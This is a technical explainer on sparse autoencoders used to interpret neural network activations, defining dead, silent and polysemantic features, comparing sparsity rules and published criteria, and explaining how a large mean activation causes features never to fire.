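# Dead, silent and polysemantic features in sparse autoencoders

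## How a sparse autoencoder works and what it means for a feature to fire

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script. But many dictionaries also hold features that never switch on (dead), features that switch on only for text nobody checked (silent, though most papers call these dead too), and features that switch on for several unrelated things (polysemantic). Telling these cases apart requires knowing how an SAE computes a feature and what counts as "on".

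The literature uses the word "feature" both for the units of an SAE and for whatever the language model represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, avoid this ambiguity by calling the SAE's units "latents". Below, "feature" always means one unit of an SAE's dictionary. A "model concept" is something that the studied model represents and uses, whether or not any feature matches it.

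### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many SAE papers use, the main list is 768 numbers long. This list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions.

Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space. On that view, the activation at the token "Canada" is roughly a sum of arrows, one for each concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that these concepts probably include "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A longer arrow means that the concept is more strongly present.

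One way to look for concepts in a model is to examine single neurons, meaning single entries of the vector in layers where the model applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Some neurons respond to one recognizable concept, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give a typical counterexample from a small model, a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a reader who knows it is on can infer very little about the input.

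The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with d dimensions fits at most d directions at right angles to one another, but the number that fit at nearly right angles grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a small network with five inputs of varying importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the inputs were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

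Arrows that are not quite perpendicular interfere with each other, so one active concept looks like faint activity in several others. This interference is less of a problem when concepts are rare, because they are seldom active together. A nonlinear step can filter out the faint signals, although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in toy models this filtering also shrinks the real values. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more concepts than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out one neuron per concept.

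Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that mixed neurons do not prove it, since they can arise in other ways. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a model has a single on/off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token correctly after A but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though the model has no superposition.

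### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If concepts lie along directions that no single neuron picks out, an SAE can learn those directions from examples. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

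The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes one number for each feature i, the pre-activation:

pᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

Here x is the activation, a vector of d numbers. The vector b, also d numbers long, is a bias that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The vector wᵢ holds the encoder weights of feature i, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". The single number cᵢ is the feature's own bias. (Some papers leave out the subtraction of b. This makes no difference to what the encoder can compute, because cᵢ can absorb it.)

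A sparsity step, written σ, then sets most of the pre-activations to zero. What remains is the list of feature values:

f = σ(p)

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from these values:

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction, n is the number of features, and vᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature contributes to the sum. Papers usually stack the wᵢ as rows of a matrix W_enc and the vᵢ as columns of a matrix W_dec.

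A feature fires on a token when its value fᵢ is above zero. A positive pre-activation may not be enough, because the sparsity step can still set fᵢ to zero. The SAE's L0 is the average number of features that fire per token.

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is a sparsity penalty, where S(f) grows as the features fire more and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions add a third term to make features that have stopped firing fire again. The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful, and training uses no labels and no information about what the language model does with the activation afterwards. If the features turn out to be interpretable, that is a by-product of reconstructing each activation from only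 a few of them.

Bricken and colleagues used the L1 norm for S, which here is the sum of all the feature values. A plain count of the firing features would be the natural choice, but it does not change when the weights change by a tiny amount, so ordinary gradient descent has no slope to follow. The L1 norm has two known side effects. It pushes every value towards zero, including values that ought to be large. It also leaves a loophole, because halving fᵢ and doubling the length of vᵢ halves that feature's penalty without changing the reconstruction. The standard fix for the loophole is to hold every decoder direction at length one.

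### Four sparsity steps

SAEs differ mostly in σ.

**ReLU**, which Bricken and colleagues use in their SAEs, keeps a pre-activation if it is above zero and otherwise replaces it with zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes its weakness. A feature's pre-activation can be high when its concept is present, and low but often still slightly positive when the concept is absent. ReLU keeps all those small positive values. Lowering the bias cᵢ removes them, but it also reduces every true firing by the same amount, so the SAE underestimates how strongly the concept is present.

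Rajamanoharan and colleagues propose **JumpReLU** as a remedy. It gives each feature its own threshold θᵢ, leaves pre-activations above θᵢ unchanged, and sets all others to zero. Their loss penalizes the number of features that fire. Because this count has no usable slope for training, they substitute an artificial one that is non-zero only when a pre-activation falls within a narrow window around the threshold.

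**TopK** has no threshold at all. For each token it keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. Gao and colleagues could then drop the penalty from the loss, since k fixes L0 directly. (Their code also applies a ReLU, which rarely matters because the k largest values are almost always positive.)

**BatchTopK** applies the same idea to a whole batch of tokens. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, regardless of which tokens they belong to, so k is only the average number of features per token. In one of their SAEs, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. The start-of-text marker, whose activation carries little information, was among the tokens with very few active features.

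Under ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a feature fires depends only on its own pre-activation, while under TopK it also depends on the pre-activations of the other features. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a feature can have positive pre-activations and still never rank among the top k. Under BatchTopK, whether a feature fires also depends on the other tokens in the batch.

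That last dependence would be awkward in use because the same sentence could get different features in different batches. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold for all features. They calculate it by averaging the smallest surviving value in each of a number of batches. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with a single shared θ. Recent work such as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this method.

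Switching from the training rule to a fixed threshold changes which features fire and can worsen reconstruction. Gao and colleagues tried a fixed threshold on SAEs they had trained with TopK. It did as well as TopK only while fewer features fired than in training; beyond that point, reconstruction was worse. A firing count for such an SAE is therefore of little use unless the reader knows whether it was measured with the training rule or the threshold.

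### One token by hand

A made-up SAE with two dimensions and four features illustrates these rules. Let b be zero, every bias cᵢ be −0.5, and each feature's decoder direction equal its encoder weights. Token A has the activation x = (3, 1). The pre-activation of feature 3 is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 2.1, and the others are calculated the same way. The last three columns give the feature values after each sparsity step.

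| Feature | Encoder weights | Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU, all thresholds 1 | TopK, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under ReLU, features 1, 2 and 3 fire, and the reconstruction is (3.76, 2.18), with a squared error of about 1.97. Under TopK, only feature 1 fires, and the reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. ReLU has the larger error despite using more features because features 1 and 3 point in similar directions, so part of the input is counted twice. Training would adjust the weights to reduce such overlaps.

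A second token, B, has the activation (1, 1), which gives pre-activations of 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and −1.5. Under TopK with k = 1, only feature 3 fires, because its pre-activation of 0.9 is the largest. Feature 3 did not fire on A, even though its pre-activation there was 2.1, because feature 1's was larger.

If both tokens are in one batch under BatchTopK, still with k = 1, the SAE keeps the two largest of the eight values, 2.5 and 2.1. Both belong to token A, so features 1 and 3 fire there and nothing fires on B. If averaging over many batches then gives a fixed threshold of 0.8, token A keeps its two features, but feature 3 now fires on B as well, because its value there is 0.9. This happens even though no weight has changed.

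### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, a researcher runs the language model and the SAE over a corpus (a particular set of text), records where the feature fires, and reads the examples where its value is highest. If these are all in Arabic script, the researcher labels the feature "Arabic script". With thousands or millions of features, researchers mostly use another language model to read the examples. Barez and colleagues describe automated pipelines that infer a concept from the inputs on which a feature fires most strongly.

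The top examples can make a feature look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues checked their Arabic-script feature at every level of firing. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share was 98% where the feature's value was above 5, but only 25% where it barely fired. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on stop" scored well on an automated test because the score depended more on covering the real firings than on excluding false ones.

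A feature can also be labeled by its effect on the model's output. Each feature adds its decoder direction to the activation. Multiplying that direction by the weights that lead from that layer to the model's scores for each token in its vocabulary gives an estimate of which next tokens the feature makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues did this for a one-layer model, where the estimate is fairly accurate because little stands between the features and the output. In a deeper model, the estimate leaves out how later layers transform the direction. For the Arabic-script feature in the one-layer model, most tokens scored near zero, and the few with large positive scores were largely Arabic characters and fragments of them. To check the estimate, the team set the feature to zero on Arabic text, which made the model's predictions of Arabic tokens worse.

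A feature with no recorded firings has no top examples, so it can't be labeled from them. Projecting the feature onto the vocabulary still gives a list of tokens, because the projection uses only the weights. The list shows which tokens the feature would promote if it fired, but not which inputs, if any, would make it fire.

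## Exact definitions of the three cases

If a feature never fires on a corpus, either no input can make it fire or the corpus lacks the text that would. To tell which, we need to know which vectors make the feature fire and whether the language model can produce any of them.

### Three nested sets

The largest set, V, contains all vectors of the right length. For GPT-2 small, this means every list of 768 numbers, including lists the model never computes.

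The set of reachable activations, R, is the subset of V containing every vector that the model produces, at the layer the SAE reads, on at least one possible input. An input is any string of tokens that fits in the model's context window, including gibberish. GPT-2 small takes up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ inputs of full length, so R is finite but impossible to list in practice.

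C is the set of activations in R that occur on a given corpus. A corpus of 10 million tokens produces at most 10 million of them. Each activation depends on the tokens before it in the passage, so C depends on how the researcher splits the text into passages as well as on the words.

Each feature i also has a firing region Fᵢ, the set of all vectors on which it fires. Under ReLU, this is the half-space where the feature's pre-activation is positive, and under JumpReLU, the half-space where it exceeds the threshold θᵢ. Under TopK, it is the set of vectors on which fewer than k other features have a higher pre-activation, so its shape depends on the weights of the whole dictionary. A BatchTopK feature has a firing region only after a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.

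The three cases are then:

- Feature i is dead if Fᵢ contains no vector from R.
- Feature i is silent on a corpus if Fᵢ contains no vector from C but at least one from R.
- Feature i is polysemantic if the inputs whose activations fall in Fᵢ belong to two or more unrelated concepts.

The made-up SAE with two dimensions and four features shows the difference between dead and silent features. Its feature 4 has encoder weights (−1, 0) and a bias of −0.5, so under ReLU it fires whenever the first number of the activation is below −0.5. If the language model never produces a negative first number, feature 4 is dead, even though almost half of all vectors would make it fire. If instead a single odd input produces the activation (−2, 1), the pre-activation is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and feature 4 fires. It is then silent, rather than dead, on every corpus that lacks this input. The SAE's weights are identical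 in the two cases. Whether a feature is dead usually depends on the language model as well as the SAE, so inspecting the SAE alone is rarely enough to tell.

Any ReLU feature with non-zero encoder weights fires on some vector in V, so finding such a vector doesn't show that the feature is alive. Showing that requires finding an input that makes it fire.

### What follows from the definitions

For a given corpus, every feature is exactly one of dead, silent or firing. A feature that fires on any input is not dead, and this holds as long as the weights don't change. Zero firings on a corpus, however large, can't prove that a feature is dead, because the definition of dead covers all of R. The proof has to come from the weights or from some limit on what the model can produce.

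Silence is defined relative to a corpus, so a feature that is silent on English novels may fire constantly on computer code. Adding text to a corpus can end a feature's silence but can't cause it.

A dead feature can't be polysemantic, since it never fires, but a silent one can be. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "bank" in both financial and geographical contexts. This feature might be silent on a corpus of chemistry papers, look monosemantic on financial news, and turn out to be polysemantic on general web text. A claim that a feature is monosemantic therefore also depends on the corpus used to test it.

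Calling a feature polysemantic, unlike calling it dead or silent, requires judging which concepts are unrelated. With artificial data, there is at least a known list of concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that generates activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions and scores each SAE feature as a detector of its best-matching concept. The feature's precision is the share of its firings on which that concept is present. Low precision means that the feature also fires on something else, but this may be a closely related concept, since the benchmark arranges 10,880 of its concepts in hierarchies. With a real language model, researchers have no such list and must decide from examples.

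Published definitions of "dead" differ in which inputs they cover. Simon and colleagues use the strict sense, a feature that never activates on any input, which matches the definition above. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) applies the word to features that do not activate on any input from a dataset, which includes silent features too. The paper reports that prompts written to activate these features made 576 of them fire.

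A third version falls between these. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) divides features by their average value over the whole data distribution. Feature values are never negative, so a feature that averages zero has no chance of firing on text drawn from that distribution. Such a feature is dead if every possible input has a nonzero chance of appearing. But if the distribution leaves out all Thai text, for example, a feature for Thai would also average zero while being only silent.

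### Neurons with no firings in 20 million tokens

Researchers were asking whether a zero count means death for the language model's own neurons before SAEs became common. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which feedforward neurons fired in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Each of these neurons passes through a ReLU. Their corpus of over 20 million tokens mixed Wikipedia, Reddit comments, code, mathematics problems, court documents, medical abstracts and proceedings of the European Parliament.

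In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired. All the layers with many such neurons were in the first half of the network, and practically every neuron in the second half fired at some point. Larger models had more neurons that never fired, and their other neurons fired less often.

Voita and colleagues asked whether these neurons were "completely dead", meaning that nothing could activate them, or whether they responded to patterns too rare to have turned up (silent, in this report's terms). They left the question open because their argument worked either way. They suggest that early layers deal with a limited number of simple patterns, such as particular words, and so have enough neurons to reserve some for individual patterns. Neurons reserved for very rare patterns would fit that account well.

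Some of their other results make the second reading plausible. In the 66-billion-parameter model, they found 5,351 neurons that each detect a handful of tokens, mostly variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". A neuron that detects a word missing from the 20 million tokens would have a count of zero. Feeding the model every token in its vocabulary would reveal neurons that detect single tokens, but not neurons that respond only to a longer phrase.

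These percentages do not carry over to SAEs. A neuron is part of the language model, so deleting a completely dead one would never change what the model does. A dead SAE feature is instead part of a separate tool that researchers built afterwards. They may learn something from it about how the SAE's training went.

### Working definitions

Nobody can check all of R, so researchers report dead features using a rule they can compute. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, a rule they took from earlier work at Anthropic. By this rule, which does not distinguish dead features from silent ones, 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 were dead.

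MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model. GraphCast represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points (nodes) and computes a vector, called a node embedding, for each node rather than for each token. Their rule uses 5 million node embeddings.

The table compares these rules with two others. The last column applies each rule to the same feature, which fires on average once per 20,000 inputs.

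| Source | A feature counts as dead if | Feature firing once per 20,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | it has not fired in 10 million tokens | about 500 firings: not dead |
| MacMillan and Ouellette | it has not ranked in the top k for the past 5 million node embeddings | about 250 firings: not dead |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | its largest value over 10,000 training steps (10 to 50 million tokens) is no higher than a small constant | about 500 to 2,500 firings: not dead, if at least one exceeds the constant |
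| Barez and colleagues | its firing rate is below 0.01% | a rate of 0.005%: dead |

The rule in the last row is far stricter than the others. On 10 million tokens, a feature must fire 1,000 times to reach the 0.01% threshold, but only once to pass Gao and colleagues' rule. Barez and colleagues give 0.01% only as an example and say the threshold should adapt to the situation.

A fixed rate would not work for large dictionaries, because the firing rates of all features in an SAE add up to its L0. One SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small had about 2 million features and a k of 32, so its rates add up to 32. At most 32 ÷ 0.0001 = 320,000 features could then fire at a rate of 0.01% or more, and at least 84% would count as dead however well the training had gone.

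When a rule uses a window of 10,000 training steps, the amount of recent data it covers depends on how many tokens each step processes. Chaudhry and colleagues used 4,096 tokens per step when they trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, so 10,000 steps covered about 41 million tokens. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 tokens per step in most of their experiments, so 10,000 steps would cover 1.3 billion tokens. Their own window is 10 million tokens, or about 76 steps of that size.

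A large number of inputs can also cover little variety when the inputs resemble one another. GraphCast produces 40,962 embeddings for each snapshot of the atmosphere, and MacMillan and Ouellette used one snapshot every six hours. Their window of 5 million embeddings therefore holds about 122 snapshots, or one month of weather. They found features that vary with the seasons, including two that track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. If the training data ran in calendar order, a feature for a weather pattern confined to a few months could count as dead for the rest of the year.

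Chaudhry and colleagues count a feature as dead if its largest value is below a small constant, even if it isn't exactly zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also counts features as dead if their values stay near zero. A feature that fires on every token, but always faintly, would be dead under such a rule. A minimum firing rate also relaxes the definition, but it considers only how often a feature fires, not how strongly.

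Most of these rules are also used during training. Gao and colleagues, and MacMillan and Ouellette after them, use theirs to choose which features receive an extra training signal. Wrongly flagging a working feature does little harm there, since the feature only receives a signal it did not need. For a claim about a finished SAE, the count should be made with the final weights, because a feature counted during training may have last fired 9 million tokens earlier, with weights it no longer has.

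Chaudhry and colleagues also measure a recovery rate, the share of features that count as dead in one window and fire in the next. This rate includes both features revived by changes to their weights during training and features that fire only because the next window contains text that would have activated their old weights too. They also log the share of features that do not fire within a single batch, but call this measure noisy because it often marks features that fire rarely as dead.

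MacMillan and Ouellette at one point use "dead" differently, for a situation where a small set of features fires on every example and leaves the rest of the dictionary underused. Readers comparing percentages from different papers need to check which rule each paper uses.

### Hard cases

Among neurons that rarely fired, Voita and colleagues found some that fired only at the first few positions of a text. An SAE feature could similarly fire on the first token of every passage and nowhere else. Its firing rate would be 1.6% with the 64-token passages that Gao and colleagues used, 0.05% with 2,048-token passages, and 0.003% with 32,000-token passages. The last rate is low enough for the feature to count as dead under a 0.01% rule. If the researcher removed first tokens from the corpus, the feature would become silent. Voita and colleagues left out the start-of-text token when they searched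 for token detectors, because it accounted for most of the firings of many neurons.

The same feature is also hard to classify as polysemantic or monosemantic. The first words of a thousand texts have little in common, so the feature looks polysemantic to anyone who reads only the words, but it is monosemantic if "start of a text" counts as a concept. Applying the definition therefore requires deciding what counts as a concept, and position is easy to overlook. Voita and colleagues tested for dependence on position by calculating how much a neuron's firing reveals about the current position in the text (the mutual information between the two), and selected neurons that scored above 0.05. That test would miss a neuron that fires on the first of 2,048 positions and nowhere else, because such a neuron is off nearly all the time and scores only about 0.004 with natural logarithms.

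A feature can also have positive pre-activations but never be among the k largest under TopK. If we add a fifth feature to the made-up SAE, with the same encoder weights as feature 3, (0.6, 0.8), but a bias of −1 instead of −0.5, its pre-activation is always 0.5 below that of feature 3. Under TopK with k = 1, it never fires on any vector in V, so here we can prove from the weights alone that it is dead. With k = 2, it fires on the activation (3, 4), where its pre-activation is 4, feature 3's is 4.5 and no other feature's is above 3.5. Under ReLU, it fires on token A, where its pre-activation is 1.6.

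A claim that a feature is dead therefore has to specify the sparsity step, since a feature that is dead under TopK may fire if a fixed threshold replaces TopK. In a real SAE, where thousands of features compete, the weights will seldom provide such a simple proof that a feature is dead. A feature that never ranks in the top k on one corpus may still do so on another.

A feature that fires once in a billion tokens is not dead, but it is silent on nearly every corpus of 10 million tokens, and all four rules in the table would usually count it as dead. Gao and colleagues trained their SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. At this constant rate, the feature would fire about 40 times during training, and each firing would stop it from counting as dead for the next 10 million tokens. It would therefore count as dead for about 99% of the training. Chaudhry and colleagues note that specific names or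 niche facts may appear only once in several million tokens, so such rarity is plausible.

The three definitions don't cover missing features, because they describe only features in the dictionary. Suppose the language model behind the made-up SAE represents some concept as the direction (0, −1). On the activation (0, −3), all four original features have negative pre-activations, so none of them fires and the reconstruction is (0, 0). If each of the four fires regularly on other tokens, the SAE has no dead features, but it still lacks a feature for this concept.

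## Why some features never fire

Training corrects a feature only through the tokens on which it fires, so a feature that never fires gets no correction. Many features already fire on no tokens when training starts.

### No firing, no gradient

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. For one token, let e = x − x̂ be the error, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. In an SAE with ReLU and an L1 penalty, a firing feature has these slopes:

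| Part of feature i | Slope of the loss when the feature fires |
|---|---|
| Decoder direction vᵢ | −2fᵢe |
| Bias cᵢ | λ − 2(e · vᵢ) |
| Encoder weights wᵢ | (λ − 2(e · vᵢ))(x − b) |

If the feature does not fire, all three slopes are zero. The first contains fᵢ, which is zero. The other two pass through the ReLU, which is flat below zero, so a tiny change to wᵢ or cᵢ leaves both fᵢ and the loss unchanged. The gradient therefore does not move the feature toward firing, even if vᵢ points exactly along the error and the feature would be very useful. TopK has the same effect on a feature outside the top k, even one with a positive pre-activation. A feature that fires very rarely still gets an update each time it fires.

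Two changes elsewhere in the SAE can still revive a stuck feature. Every pre-activation depends on the shared bias b, so changing b can raise a negative pre-activation above zero. Under TopK, the pre-activations of other features can also shrink until the stuck feature's pre-activation is among the k largest.

Revived features do not always stay active. Adam, the optimizer that most SAE papers use, keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight. Simon and colleagues describe how these averages go stale while a feature is inactive. If the feature then fires briefly, the stale averages can produce an oversized update that makes it inactive again.

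### A constant part and a varying part

Simon and colleagues found that, in the models worst affected by dead features, most features already failed to fire with their random starting weights. They had initially guessed that unusual activations distort the gradients and slowly break the SAE during training.

Their explanation starts from the mean activation μ, the average of x over many tokens. At the start of training the biases are zero, so the pre-activation is wᵢ · x, which splits into two parts:

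pᵢ = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every token. It is positive if the feature's encoder weights point roughly along the mean and negative if they point away from it. The second part, the signal, varies with the token. If the shift is large and negative, the signal may never be big enough to bring the total above zero.

The made-up two-dimensional SAE shows this. Its tokens A and B have the activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), so μ is (2, 1). Feature 4 has encoder weights (−1, 0) and a bias of −0.5, which gives it a constant part of −2.5. Its signal is −1 on A and +1 on B, for totals of −3.5 and −1.5, so it fires on neither. Feature 1 has the opposite weights, (1, 0), and a constant part of 1.5, so it fires on both. Neither feature distinguishes the two tokens by whether it fires. If b were (2, 1) instead of zero, both constant parts would be −0.5, and feature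 1 would fire only on A and feature 4 only on B.

Simon and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one dimension of the activation is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature whose weight on the large dimension is 0.01 is shifted by +10 and fires on every input. A feature with a weight of −0.01 is shifted by −10 and never fires. They found such large dimensions, nearly constant across inputs, in the models where most features fail to fire.

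To measure how strongly the mean dominates, they define

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension and the bars denote the length of a vector. In the example with tokens A and B, μ has length 2.24 and σ is (1, 0), so γ is 2.24.

### Death by ReLU and death by TopK

γ is enough to predict how many features will fail to fire at the start of training. This prediction assumes that the encoder weights start as random unit vectors and that each feature's signal follows a normal distribution across tokens.

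In d dimensions, the shifts of different features then spread around zero with a standard deviation of about ‖μ‖/√d. The signal of a typical feature spreads across tokens with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. A feature with a shift of −t fires on a token only if its signal there exceeds t. Among N tokens, the expected number of such tokens is

N × [1 − Φ(t√d / ‖σ‖)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Simon and colleagues count the feature as dead when this expected number falls below one. That happens when t exceeds C standard deviations of the signal, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). The cut-off is a convention, since a feature exactly on it still has about a 63% chance of firing at least once. The share of features with a shift below the cut-off is

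P(death by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the formula applies equally to models with 4,096 dimensions and to AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model of molecular structure, which has 384.

Under TopK, a feature must beat its competitors as well as zero. When γ is large, the shifts of different features lie so far apart that the signals can hardly reorder them, and nearly the same k features win on every token. The value a feature has to reach is then roughly the one that only k of the n shifts exceed. Putting this value in place of zero gives

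P(death by TopK) = Φ(tₖ − C/γ), where tₖ = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

This second share includes the features that ReLU alone would rule out. For a dictionary of 8,192 features with k = 64, tₖ is 2.42. As γ grows, the share of features that are dead under ReLU approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. The share under TopK approaches 1 − k/n, which is 99.2% for this dictionary.

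The table applies both formulas to this dictionary. C is about 4.26 for 100,000 tokens and about 5.2 for 10 million.

| γ | ReLU, 100,000 tokens | ReLU, 10 million tokens | TopK, 100,000 tokens | TopK, 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 10% | 91% | 87% |
| 8 | 30% | 26% | 97% | 96% |
| 20 | 42% | 40% | 99% | 98% |

The predicted number of "dead" features therefore depends on how much data the researcher checks. At γ = 8, about one in eight of the ReLU features that seem dead on 100,000 tokens are only silent on that sample and would fire somewhere in 10 million. Simon and colleagues call the dependence on N weak, which is true at high γ. At γ = 2, however, the ReLU prediction falls from 1.7% to 0.5%, so more than two-thirds of the features counted as dead on the small sample would fire on the large one.

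In measurements on real models, the count levelled off at around 100,000 examples. That supports using a sample of this size, but the formula still doesn't separate dead features from silent ones. As N grows without limit, so does C, and the predicted share goes to zero. The assumption of a normal distribution fails at some point, because a real model's activations are bounded and a normal distribution is not.

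### Evidence from 19 models

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial activations, where they could set γ directly. Each activation was a sum of 5 out of 100 known directions in 50 dimensions, plus a constant offset in one dimension. Each time they raised the offset, a larger share of features never fired. The ReLU formula closely matched the observed rates, and the TopK formula became accurate above γ = 3.

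They then collected activations from 454 combinations of model and layer. The 19 models included language models such as GPT-2, vision models, protein models and a DNA model. For each combination, they compared γ with the share of features that fired on none of 100,000 held-out examples before any training. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK.

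The 454 combinations provide less evidence than 454 independent ones would, because layers of the same model resemble one another. ESM3, a protein model, contributes 47 of them and AlphaFold3 only one. But the relation also holds within model families, so γ probably doesn't just separate protein models from language models.

The correlations also depend on how γ is computed. The team rescaled every token's activation to a standard size before computing γ, although the SAEs read the original activations. They did this because changing an activation's length multiplies all its starting pre-activations by the same number, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Without the rescaling, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B reverses to −0.61.

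On some layers the ReLU formula predicts too many dead features. In ESM3 and in a smaller protein model, layers with γ between about 5 and 15 had 5–15% fewer features dead by ReLU than predicted, because signals in these layers reach extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 samples was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with a predicted 4.3. The formula would therefore predict that a feature with a shift of −6 standard deviations is dead, but a few unusual inputs make it fire.

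### Why training repairs the problem slowly

In principle, training should fix a mean offset by itself, since the SAE can learn to subtract it through b. Simon and colleagues found that this happens with artificial data, but at very different speeds for the two kinds of death.

At γ = 20, the features that had lost the TopK competition recovered within about 200,000 training steps. They recovered just as fast with b frozen, which suggests that the other features caused the recovery. Features aligned with the mean first grow to reproduce it, then their values shrink, which opens places in the top k. The features with permanently negative pre-activations recovered much more slowly, as b approached μ, and never recovered with b frozen. Some still did not fire after 2 million steps, or about 8 billion training examples. At γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of all features still did not fire by then.

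The slopes in the table account for part of the delay. The slope for the encoder weights contains the factor x − b, which is large when the mean is large, while the slope for a bias has no such factor. Features therefore learn to reproduce the mean long before b does, and little error then remains to move b further.

The shrinking that revives some features also pushes others below zero, where the ReLU silences them. These new deaths offset about half of the revivals at γ = 20 and nearly all of them at γ = 30. The number of dead features can therefore stay flat even when many features die and many others revive.

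Recovery time also depends on the absolute size of the mean, which γ does not capture. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and in both about 98% of features failed to fire at the start. But the mean is about 80,000 long in AlphaFold3 and about 500 long in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of features still failed to fire in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in the ESM3 layer.

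### Subtracting the mean

If the offset is the cause, starting with b equal to the mean should prevent these deaths. Simon and colleagues tested this without any other remedy. The change cut the share of features that did not fire at the start of training from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It made little difference on GPT-2, where γ is low. This test is stronger evidence than the correlations because it removes only the supposed cause.

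On ESM3, the team also checked whether the additional features were any use. They took 187 biological annotations from Swiss-Prot, a protein database, and counted how many had at least one feature that detected them with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of a feature's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.)

| Features in the dictionary | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
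|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

SAEs with 2,048 features and centering captured more concepts than SAEs with 8,192 features and no centering. The 187 concepts are a favourable selection from 833, chosen because an earlier protein model's features had detected them at least moderately well. The comparison is fair because both kinds of SAE were tested on the same list, but the totals are a poor measure of how much of protein biology either one covers.

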